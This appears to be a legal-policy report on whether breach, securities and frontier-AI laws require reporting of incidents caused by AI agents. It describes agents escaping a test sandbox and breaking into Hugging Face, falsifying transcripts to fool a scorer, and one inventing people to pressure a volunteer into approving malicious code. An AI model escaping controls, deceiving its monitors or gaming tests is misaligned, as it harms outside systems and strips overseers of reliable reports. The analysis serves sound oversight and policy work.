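If the server holds no personal data, the GDPR, HIPAA, the state breach laws and the Australian scheme do not apply, however much control the agent gained. If the server holds customer records, the GDPR may apply, because the agent could have opened them. The owner would have to check its own logs to find out whether the agent did. Those logs may not be detailed enough, or may no longer exist after six weeks.

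NIS2 could apply if the owner is, for example, a large cloud provider. A more detailed 2024 EU regulation covers cloud providers and some other digital businesses, and it counts a successful intrusion as significant if it is "suspectedly malicious" and capable of causing severe disruption. An owner that discovers an unknown intruder will normally suspect malice, but may not if an AI developer has just emailed to apologise. The same intrusion could therefore be reportable before the email arrives and arguably not afterwards. DORA's detailed rules also give special weight to malicious access. Legislators presumably used "malicious" to separate attacks from technical faults, but an AI agent can do what an attacker does without anyone having instructed or intended an attack.

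CIRCIA would add little for now because it is not yet in force. Once it is, it will cover the server's owner only if the owner runs critical infrastructure and the incident is substantial. Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the rule as one for companies that "become victims of cybersecurity incidents". That description also fits the other laws, except the Cyber Resilience Act.

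None of these laws clearly requires the developer to tell the server's owner, and Merken and Scarcella write that a US developer may have no clear duty to tell the public either. A developer could come under a breach law in two less obvious ways. First, if its agent brings back personal data, the developer now holds that data and arguably becomes responsible for it under the GDPR. If the agent then posts the data on an outside service, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face credentials, the developer might have a reportable breach of its own. Second, a developer that is also a cloud provider under NIS2 might have to report if its agent compromised the developer's own systems before leaving them. Both arguments apply only in particular circumstances, and neither gives the server's owner a right to be told by the developer.

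The penalties are therefore uneven. A European company that fails to notice an agent in its customer database can be fined for inadequate security, and fined again if it responds too slowly after learning of the breach. The developer that knew and said nothing has not broken the notification rules, although it may have broken other laws. It can also determine when the victim's notification period begins by choosing when to send the evidence.

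The GDPR contains a partial model for closing this gap. A *processor*, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The EDPB says the processor only needs to establish that a breach has occurred and does not have to assess the risk first. The controller then decides whom else to tell. This division of work would suit agent incidents, since the developer knows what its agent did and the server's owner knows what harm could result. The rule does not apply to the developer in the example because it covers only companies that handle data on the controller's instructions.

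Breach law does cover many ordinary deployments. When a hospital hires an AI company to run an agent on patient records, the company would normally be the processor and the hospital the controller, so a leak by the agent gives each of them a duty to notify. Breach law is therefore better suited to agents working for a customer than to agents that escape from a test and enter a stranger's systems. It does not help with the false homicide tip or the visa forms, where the agent used a public channel and, as far as is known, exposed nobody's data.

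### Does notification work?

The best-known evidence comes from *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). US states adopted their breach laws in different years, so the paper compares states that already had a law with those that didn't. It uses identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and adjusts for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. On average, adopting a law reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%.

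This effect is modest, and an early version of the study, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of crime, because a notification letter may prompt someone to report a theft they would otherwise have missed. That would make the laws look less effective than they are.

Later work suggests that the effect of a notification law depends on who must be notified. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2022), Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar trend. Basic requirements to notify consumers had small effects, perhaps because consumers can do little once their data has been taken. Requirements to notify a state regulator, which may deter carelessness, cut identity theft reports by about 10%, as in the research that Wei and Heim cite.

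Kesari also found that identity theft reports rose by about 4% where laws did not exempt low-risk breaches. One possible reason is that people who receive many unimportant warnings stop acting on the important ones, although some of the increase could again be extra reporting rather than extra theft.

People often don't know that a breach has exposed their data. In *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed 413 people in the US real breaches that had exposed their email addresses and other details. Participants had not known about 74% of these breaches. Poorly written notices are part of the problem. In *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) analysed 161 notices and found them long and hard to read. The notices often played down the likelihood of harm and buried useful advice in paragraphs.

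These findings apply only partly to AI agents. Identity theft is a poor measure of harm when an agent has read source code or taken over a server, and the person who most needs a warning is often a security engineer who can replace a password within the hour. None of these studies measures the value of such a warning. The result for regulators is probably more relevant, because AI developers, like other companies, can spend more or less on preventing incidents. The finding about low-risk breaches is a reason to be selective about mass notices to individuals, but it is much less relevant to whether to tell one company that an agent has been inside its systems.

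Reporting thresholds are hard to set by the number of people affected. The OAIC received 527 notifications in the first half of 2024, and 63% of the breaches affected 100 people or fewer, while one affected more than 10 million. A minimum of more than 100 people would have excluded most of these notifications, but small breaches can be very serious for the people concerned, such as when a few patients' records are exposed.

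Late notice is a particular problem when a breach involves several organisations, as nearly all breaches by AI agents do. The OAIC observed delays in telling individuals about multi-party breaches. In one case, two years after a contractor moved a company's database, the company learned that its clients' data was for sale on the dark web. The intruder had got in through a developer the contractor hired without the company's knowledge.

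Another OAIC case shows that an organisation can notify people before it has all the facts. Someone had broken into the systems of the organisation's cloud provider, and the provider could not say which files, if any, the intruder had seen. The organisation knew what it had stored there, worked out that the sensitive information of about 80 people might be at risk, and notified them and the regulator within two days of learning of the breach. The provider's forensic investigation took six months, after which the organisation had to notify two more people.

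## When must a listed company tell its investors?

A company listed in the United States must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted this rule in 2023 to help people decide whether to buy, hold or sell shares. The rule does little to help someone whose server an AI agent has entered, and it often does not apply to the company whose agent entered it.

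### How the four-day rule works

Listed companies report important events on Form 8-K, which has a numbered item for each type of event. Item 1.05 is for material cybersecurity incidents. In its release on the rule, the SEC (2023) takes its test of *materiality* from Supreme Court cases, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) points out that when an event's outcome is uncertain, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Even a small chance that a company will lose its largest customer because of an incident may therefore be material.

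The SEC declined to set a monetary threshold for disclosure. Damage to a company's reputation and the prospect of lawsuits or investigations can matter to investors even if nobody can put a figure on them. If in doubt, companies should disclose.

The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when the break-in happens or is discovered. A company that makes this decision on a Thursday must normally file by the following Wednesday, but it may have taken weeks to decide. To prevent stalling, the rule requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the usual time and rewriting internal procedures to allow longer for assessing severity. A company also can't wait to learn the full extent of an incident if it already knows enough to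 judge it material.

Item 1.05 sets no deadline for discovering an incident, and the SEC does not generally expect companies to question their outside suppliers beyond the usual channels. If an agent enters a cloud service that holds a listed company's data, the company may learn of it months later without having broken the rule.

The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the company. The SEC had proposed requiring more details, including whether the incident was ongoing and whether the intruder had taken data, but dropped these requirements after companies objected that the details could help attackers. Companies may also leave out technical information that would hamper their response. If they don't yet know something the form requires, they must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding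 out.

Listed companies may also have to correct earlier statements. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents broke into Hugging Face was wrong. A listed company in that position would have to consider whether investors had relied on the error, although a mistake about why an agent acted would often be immaterial to them.

The US Attorney General can postpone a filing by determining in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 more days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days would need the SEC's approval. This power might matter if an agent had exploited an unrepaired flaw in software that power stations use. SEC staff have clarified that consulting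 the Justice Department about a delay does not by itself make an incident material, according to KPMG's *SEC cybersecurity guidance*.

The SEC's release says a company may alert other companies and the government immediately after discovering an incident, before it has determined whether the incident is material enough to report to investors. A listed developer therefore could not cite Item 1.05 as a reason to delay calling the owner of an affected server.

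### Two intrusions under one definition

Item 1.05 applies only to a "cybersecurity incident". This means an unauthorised event that occurs on, or is conducted through, the company's information systems and jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. "Information systems" include those the company uses but does not own.

An intrusion into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 fits the SEC's definition fairly well. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had got in through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights (the numbers that make up a trained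 model), source code or conversations. The definition covers intrusions through third-party software, and it doesn't require a criminal motive, since the SEC counts even accidents as unauthorised. Anthropic said the researchers had broken the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. If Anthropic had authorised the access, there would arguably have been no incident to report.

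Anthropic was not yet listed, so it did not have to file a Form 8-K. A listed company in the same position would have had to assess whether the incident was material to investors, and could reasonably have concluded that a leak of some contact details was not. The company makes that judgement, even though Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the intrusion was.

Suppose a listed developer's agent escapes from a test and damages a stranger's server. The escape is unauthorised and the agent works through the developer's systems, so the first two parts of the definition are satisfied. The third is harder to satisfy because the systems in jeopardy belong to somebody else. The definition refers to the systems of "a registrant", which is the SEC's word for a company that files reports with it. Item 1.05 covers incidents that a company itself experiences, so there is only a weak argument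 for reading "a registrant" literally enough to include a listed victim. A listed victim has to assess the incident for its own investors.

A developer could still come within the definition in two ways. First, its agent might compromise the developer's own network on the way out, as OpenAI's agents did when they took control of an internal software server. The rule also covers a series of related occurrences, so a listed developer might have to assess several such episodes together. Second, the developer might be a customer of the victim, as OpenAI was of Hugging Face, and a service that holds a company's data is a system the company uses. It would be odd, though, if a developer's duty to report a break-in depended on whether it had an account with the victim.

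Google's case shows that the rule may require little in practice. Its parent company, Alphabet, was already listed at the time of the Gemini break-ins, which became public only in September. Even if the definition had covered intrusions into third parties' systems, Alphabet could probably have judged the break-ins immaterial to a company of its size.

The test compares the harm with the size of the company. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If one of its agents damaged a hospital's systems and Anthropic paid the hospital $50 million, that would be about 0.3% of the quarter's revenue. The same incident could be material to a small developer, and it could be disastrous for the hospital.

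### Other duties to investors

A company can voluntarily use Item 8.01 of Form 8-K to report any event it thinks investors would want to know about. Regulation FD bars companies from giving material information to selected investors or analysts before everyone else. A developer that described an agent incident to a fund manager might therefore have to publish the information, but the rule doesn't require it to tell anyone in the first place.

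Annual reports must include *risk factors*, the main things that could make an investment lose value. They must also cover significant lawsuits and uncertainties that could affect the company's results. These requirements are broader than Item 1.05 because they don't depend on whose computer an agent entered, but they are also slower. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter, which could delay disclosure further (summarized by the law firm Paul, Weiss in *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option*, 2026). Under that option, an incident in January might first appear in a report covering the period to the end of June.

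Antifraud rules forbid companies from misleading investors with false statements or half-truths, but they do not create a general duty to disclose every incident. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two actual intrusions. A developer that warned investors its agents "could" escape, when some already had, would run a similar risk if the escapes were material and not yet public. Strauss and colleagues note that antifraud rules also cover private companies that sell shares. According to Merken and Scarcella, the Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their AI systems to consumers.

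The SolarWinds case tested how far antifraud rules reach. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's network software, which gave them access to its customers' systems. SolarWinds was a victim whose product was used to harm others, somewhat like the developer of a hijacked agent. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and played down the risks.

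In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the case. He rejected the SEC's claims about how SolarWinds had first reported the attack to investors, finding that they relied on hindsight and speculation. But he let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was fraudulent. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case. Dropping a case sets no precedent, and the judge's reasoning about the website statement is still relevant to AI developers, which publish a great deal about their safeguards. It suggests that a misleading safety page could support a securities claim even though it is written for customers.

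### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and has been listed since 19 November. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, were already listed. China's Alibaba has US-listed shares too, but as a foreign company it only has to pass on to US investors the material incidents that it discloses elsewhere.

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Several concern agents, including a warning that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also wrote that a serious incident involving another developer's AI could hurt its business, and that insurers might not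 have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that misaligned behaviour inside the company could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls", which is close to what US agencies call a control incident.

Anthropic also states in its prospectus that agents that cause harm while acting for users could expose it to large and unpredictable claims, and that it is uncertain how far its contracts would protect it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) had reported on this risk in late September.

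Commentators disagree about how frank Anthropic's risk disclosures are. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. Both could be right, since 93 pages of warnings are unusual for a company but may still understate what its staff believe.

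Risk factors mostly describe what might happen. They help an investor value the shares, but an affected party, such as a police department, wouldn't learn from them that a tip was false. Securities law did not prompt Anthropic's account of the visa forms and the police tip, which came out before the prospectus.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to follow Item 1.05 like any other listed US company. It is also a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. That gives its directors a reason to notify victims, but the test for filing a Form 8-K is still whether the incident would matter to a reasonable investor.

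### How companies have used the rule

Many of the first companies to file under Item 1.05 had not found their incidents to be material. Microsoft used it in January 2024 to report that state-backed hackers had read the email of senior staff, but said it had seen no material effect on its operations and had not yet determined whether its finances would suffer. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had found to be material and to report others under Item 8.01. He was concerned that investors could not otherwise tell serious incidents from minor ones. A count of Item 1.05 filings therefore understates how often companies report incidents.

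Strauss and colleagues believe that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, has made disclosure more timely and easier to compare. They don't compare these disclosures with what companies would have disclosed without the rule, and the SEC dropped the SolarWinds case a month after they published. The SEC justified fast disclosure by citing evidence that shares can trade at the wrong price while an incident is secret, and that insiders or the attackers can profit from this.

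Attackers can use a public disclosure deadline to threaten a victim. In November 2023 the extortion group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, a maker of software for lenders. To put pressure on the company, the group complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had not reported the breach within four days. The complaint was wrong on the law, because companies did not have to file under Item 1.05 until 18 December 2023, and the four days would have started only once MeridianLink determined that the breach was material.

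Trade associations want the SEC to rescind the incident rule. They argue, according to LexBlog, that it forces companies to disclose incidents too early, which gives investors less useful information and makes class actions more likely. They say Item 8.01, Regulation FD and the general disclosure rules would still protect investors. If the SEC keeps the rule, they want it to adopt the definition that US banking regulators use, which requires actual harm to a system or its information. That would exclude incidents that only put a system in jeopardy, such as an agent gaining administrator rights and not using them. The *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), from the securities industry group SIFMA and others, asks the SEC to make matching changes for foreign companies.

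The SEC may be receptive. In January, its chair opened a review of the main disclosure requirements to remove those that produce immaterial information (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). But the four-day rule still applied in September, when Merken and Scarcella described it. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), a proposal published in November, is about executive pay and does not settle the future of Item 1.05.

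### Could securities law govern AI incidents?

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add an item to Form 8-K for AI incidents. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and an AI error that a company has to put right for its customers. A company would have to report any incident that meaningfully affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances, whatever the technical cause. They argue that the SEC's system is one of the few proven ways to assess corporate risk at scale, and that investors would reward careful companies with cheaper capital.

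Their data suggest that companies seldom volunteer bad news about AI. The data cover 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds of the filings with enough text to classify were positive, and few discussed risks or safety measures. The classification is rough because a small AI model did it, and companies also use Form 8-K for routine business news such as new contracts. Even so, Amazon made only 14 AI-related filings in almost three years, and Microsoft made ten.

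The proposed item would close the gap in the definition of a cybersecurity incident by covering damage an agent does to anyone's systems, but the incident would still have to affect the company. The 20 visa forms and the false homicide tip would probably still go unreported, unless the publicity drove away Anthropic's customers or led to an expensive investigation. An item with a lower threshold could capture such cases, but the current SEC is unlikely to want one. When the SEC (2026) proposed in May to rescind its climate disclosure rules, it said that disclosure duties should follow materiality and avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". Strauss and colleagues accept materiality as the test, but they also hope that disclosure will discipline how companies deploy AI, which is closer to what the SEC says it wants to avoid.

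The Form 8-K requirement also doesn't cover companies that stay private, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed when the brief appeared in October 2025. Strauss and colleagues blame this gap on a 2012 law that raised the number of shareholders a company can have before it must register with the SEC from 500 to 2,000, or to 500 who don't qualify as wealthy or expert investors. Employees paid in shares don't count towards the limit, and a fund that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues propose counting the people behind such funds and capping private fundraising, for example at $1 billion over a company's lifetime. These changes would bring the largest developers under the disclosure rules, but not the small businesses and individuals who deploy most agents.

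## What do the laws written for AI require?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents to a government office. These laws place the duty on the company whose model caused the incident, whereas breach laws usually place it on the victim. In most cases, the state laws apply only after somebody has been injured, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers an agent that escapes from a test. None of these reporting duties requires developers to tell the people or companies affected.

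### Who must report under the state laws, and what counts

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was in force when the 2026 incidents happened. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox. New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027, and a summary by Carahsoft, which sells software to public bodies, gives the same date for Illinois's.

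All three laws apply to *frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A business that deploys someone else's model has no duty to report. If a bank's agent harms customers, the model's developer may have to report the incident, but only after learning of it.

The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a *critical safety incident* as any of four events:

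- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

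The same four events appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became SB 315.

The laws also share a definition of *catastrophic risk*: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

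These definitions leave out some very serious events. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. If an agent escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of property, the developer would probably not have to report that either, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a slightly wider definition, which includes stolen weights if the theft leads to property damage, but that definition only helps determine which employees the section protects.

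### Deadlines, contents and penalties

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, but under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the period could start either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. The law doesn't specify which prevails, and a developer that is slow to reach a formal conclusion might argue for the later date. Illinois avoids this problem by counting its 72 hours only from reasonable belief. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed act kept that deadline.

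All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when such an incident puts someone in immediate danger of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. But this applies only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has gained control of a hospital's ventilators but has not yet hurt anyone. Patients are in obvious danger, but unless the agent deceived its developer, none of the four definitions clearly fits, and the 24-hour duty may not apply.

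The report can be short. California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain how it discovered the incident, whom the model affected or whether it has told them. If it learns more later, it may file an amended report but doesn't have to. These reporting rules therefore give a developer no express duty to correct a wrong explanation, such as the one OpenAI first gave for why its agents broke into Hugging Face. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

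Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Members of the public can also report incidents, so in principle a victim can report an agent's actions without waiting for the developer. However, the offices have to review only developers' reports.

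The public will learn little from these reports because all three states exempt them from public-records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. The states will instead publish annual summaries of anonymised, combined information, due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The laws do not provide for officials to forward a report to the company whose server an agent entered.

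In each state, only the attorney general can seek the penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for later ones. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The penalty clauses cover only "large" frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these clauses for failing to report.

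The requirement that large developers publish a safety framework may matter more. The framework must explain, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for not following it. If a developer promised in its framework to notify every affected party within two days, the attorney general could enforce that otherwise voluntary commitment. However, this gives developers a reason to promise less. California's requirement has been in force throughout 2026, while Illinois's starts in 2028.

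The state laws also allow for a federal system. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and developers can then choose to follow that instead. A developer that makes this choice violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard, even if the standard was voluntary guidance. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

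### Did the Hugging Face breach meet the state definition?

The breach injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena analyzed that clause in July and found every element uncertain. The much fuller accounts that OpenAI and METR published in August strengthen the case on some elements, but probably not on the most important one.

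The clause requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts and seemed to be trying to fool the test's scorer. These findings are better evidence of deception than the break-in.

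The agents must also have used the deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The sandbox was clearly a control, but the agents escaped it by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which is not the same as deceiving the people who built it. The falsified transcripts fit better, since developers use transcripts to monitor their agents. A regulator would probably still have to show that the agents altered the transcripts to mislead OpenAI, or that fooling the scorer counts as subverting a control.

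The exception for evaluations depends on whether the evaluation was meant to elicit the deceptive behaviour, not just the hacking. OpenAI could argue that its test was meant to elicit aggressive hacking, though Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they know, it was not designed for an attack on a real company. OpenAI would have a much better argument if it had been testing whether its models would lie to their monitors.

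The hardest element to establish is materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach resembled two of the activities in the definition, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. But it had no clear connection to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena consider the link remote because the losses were limited, and they note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions.

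A regulator could reply that the small amount of actual damage doesn't matter because the clause concerns the risk that an incident *demonstrates*. About 700 agents joined an attack that their developer had not noticed, and the same behaviour directed at a hospital network or a power company could be disastrous. This argument is reasonable, but the laws don't define "materially increased" or specify what to compare the risk with. OpenAI could equally argue that a test with safeguards switched off reveals little about the risk from its released products.

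The July analysis was the view of two lawyers, not an official ruling, but it is consistent with Fischer and Presta's later finding about breakouts in general. Arnold and Llerena consider the uncertainty a fault in the law because incident reports are supposed to give officials the information they need to judge whether an agent deceived its developer or increased catastrophic risk. Under the current rules, the developer must answer both questions alone before anyone else sees the evidence.

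The clearest deception of 2026 falls even further outside the definition. During the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code. The clause covers only deception against the developer, and the volunteer was an outsider. The institute was also the deployer, so it had no duty under these laws. The visa forms and false homicide tip that Anthropic's model sent to outsiders would be equally hard to fit into the clause, because the model is not known to have hidden anything from Anthropic.

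### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with sensitive uses. It uses *provider* for the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most powerful ones. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. They must report "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

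The Act doesn't translate that phrase into days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, with deadlines that depend on the type of incident:

| Type of incident under the Code | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
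| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Under the Code, these periods start when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July, well over a week after the break-in. The Code allows ten days for a death but only five for a cybersecurity breach, possibly because an intruder that is still active can do more damage each day, while a death may take longer to investigate.

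The Code is voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as a way for providers to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed it in 2025. A provider that doesn't sign still has to report without undue delay, but has no fixed deadline.

The EU reports contain far more than the American ones. The first report must give, as far as the provider knows, the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the provider's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. Providers can mark information as missing and add it later. They must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. They must keep the records for at least five years. The Commission has published a template for these reports, although act legal says one would expect it to have a clear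 field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

The Code also requires some attention to near misses, which the Act doesn't mention. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that near misses can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. They also feed into the company's analysis of systemic risk, but they don't have to be reported on their own. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server might have been a near miss. Under the Code, it could have led to a review inside OpenAI without a report to Brussels.

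Potential fines are much larger than in the US. Hennis gives a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover for providers of general-purpose models. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the third quarter of 2026 alone would be about $500 million.

Article 73 of the Act covers *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control medical devices. It would apply to an agent that ranks job candidates, but generally not to one that books flights or answers office email. Providers report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred, not the AI Office. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the purposes of the reporting duty.

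According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide on a site for software developers, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, shortened to ten days for a death and two days for widespread infringements and the most severe categories. The first report can be incomplete. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

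When the European Commission announced its draft guidance in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. It later proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the rules that took effect on 2 August 2026, including enforcement for general-purpose models and the start of transparency rules, but does not mention any duties for high-risk systems.

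The causal link requirement will be difficult to apply when several agents interact. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent cancels a patient's treatment because a supplier's agent wrongly reported that a drug was unavailable. Each agent's provider could argue that its own system worked as designed and that the other caused the harm. It helps that a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report, but both providers may lack the records that would show the link.

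| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
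| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | At most 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Is a hack a "serious incident"?

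The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't list cyberattacks as such, so Fischer and Presta think it arguably leaves out the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding, so a provider could challenge that interpretation in court.

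Even the Code's wording is open to argument. It mentions cyberattacks alongside the theft of model weights, which happens to a developer, so a company could claim that the category covers attacks on its model but not attacks by it. This reading would defeat much of the purpose of reporting, since an agent that breaks into other people's systems is a more obvious danger to the public than many attacks on a developer.

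Bastians and Herbosch (2026), however, conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. If an agent exposed customer records and thereby infringed data-protection law, the incident might qualify under the category of fundamental rights even if nobody was hurt, because the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The duty to report could therefore depend on which files the agent opened, since an incident in which it copied only source code would be much harder to fit into the definition.

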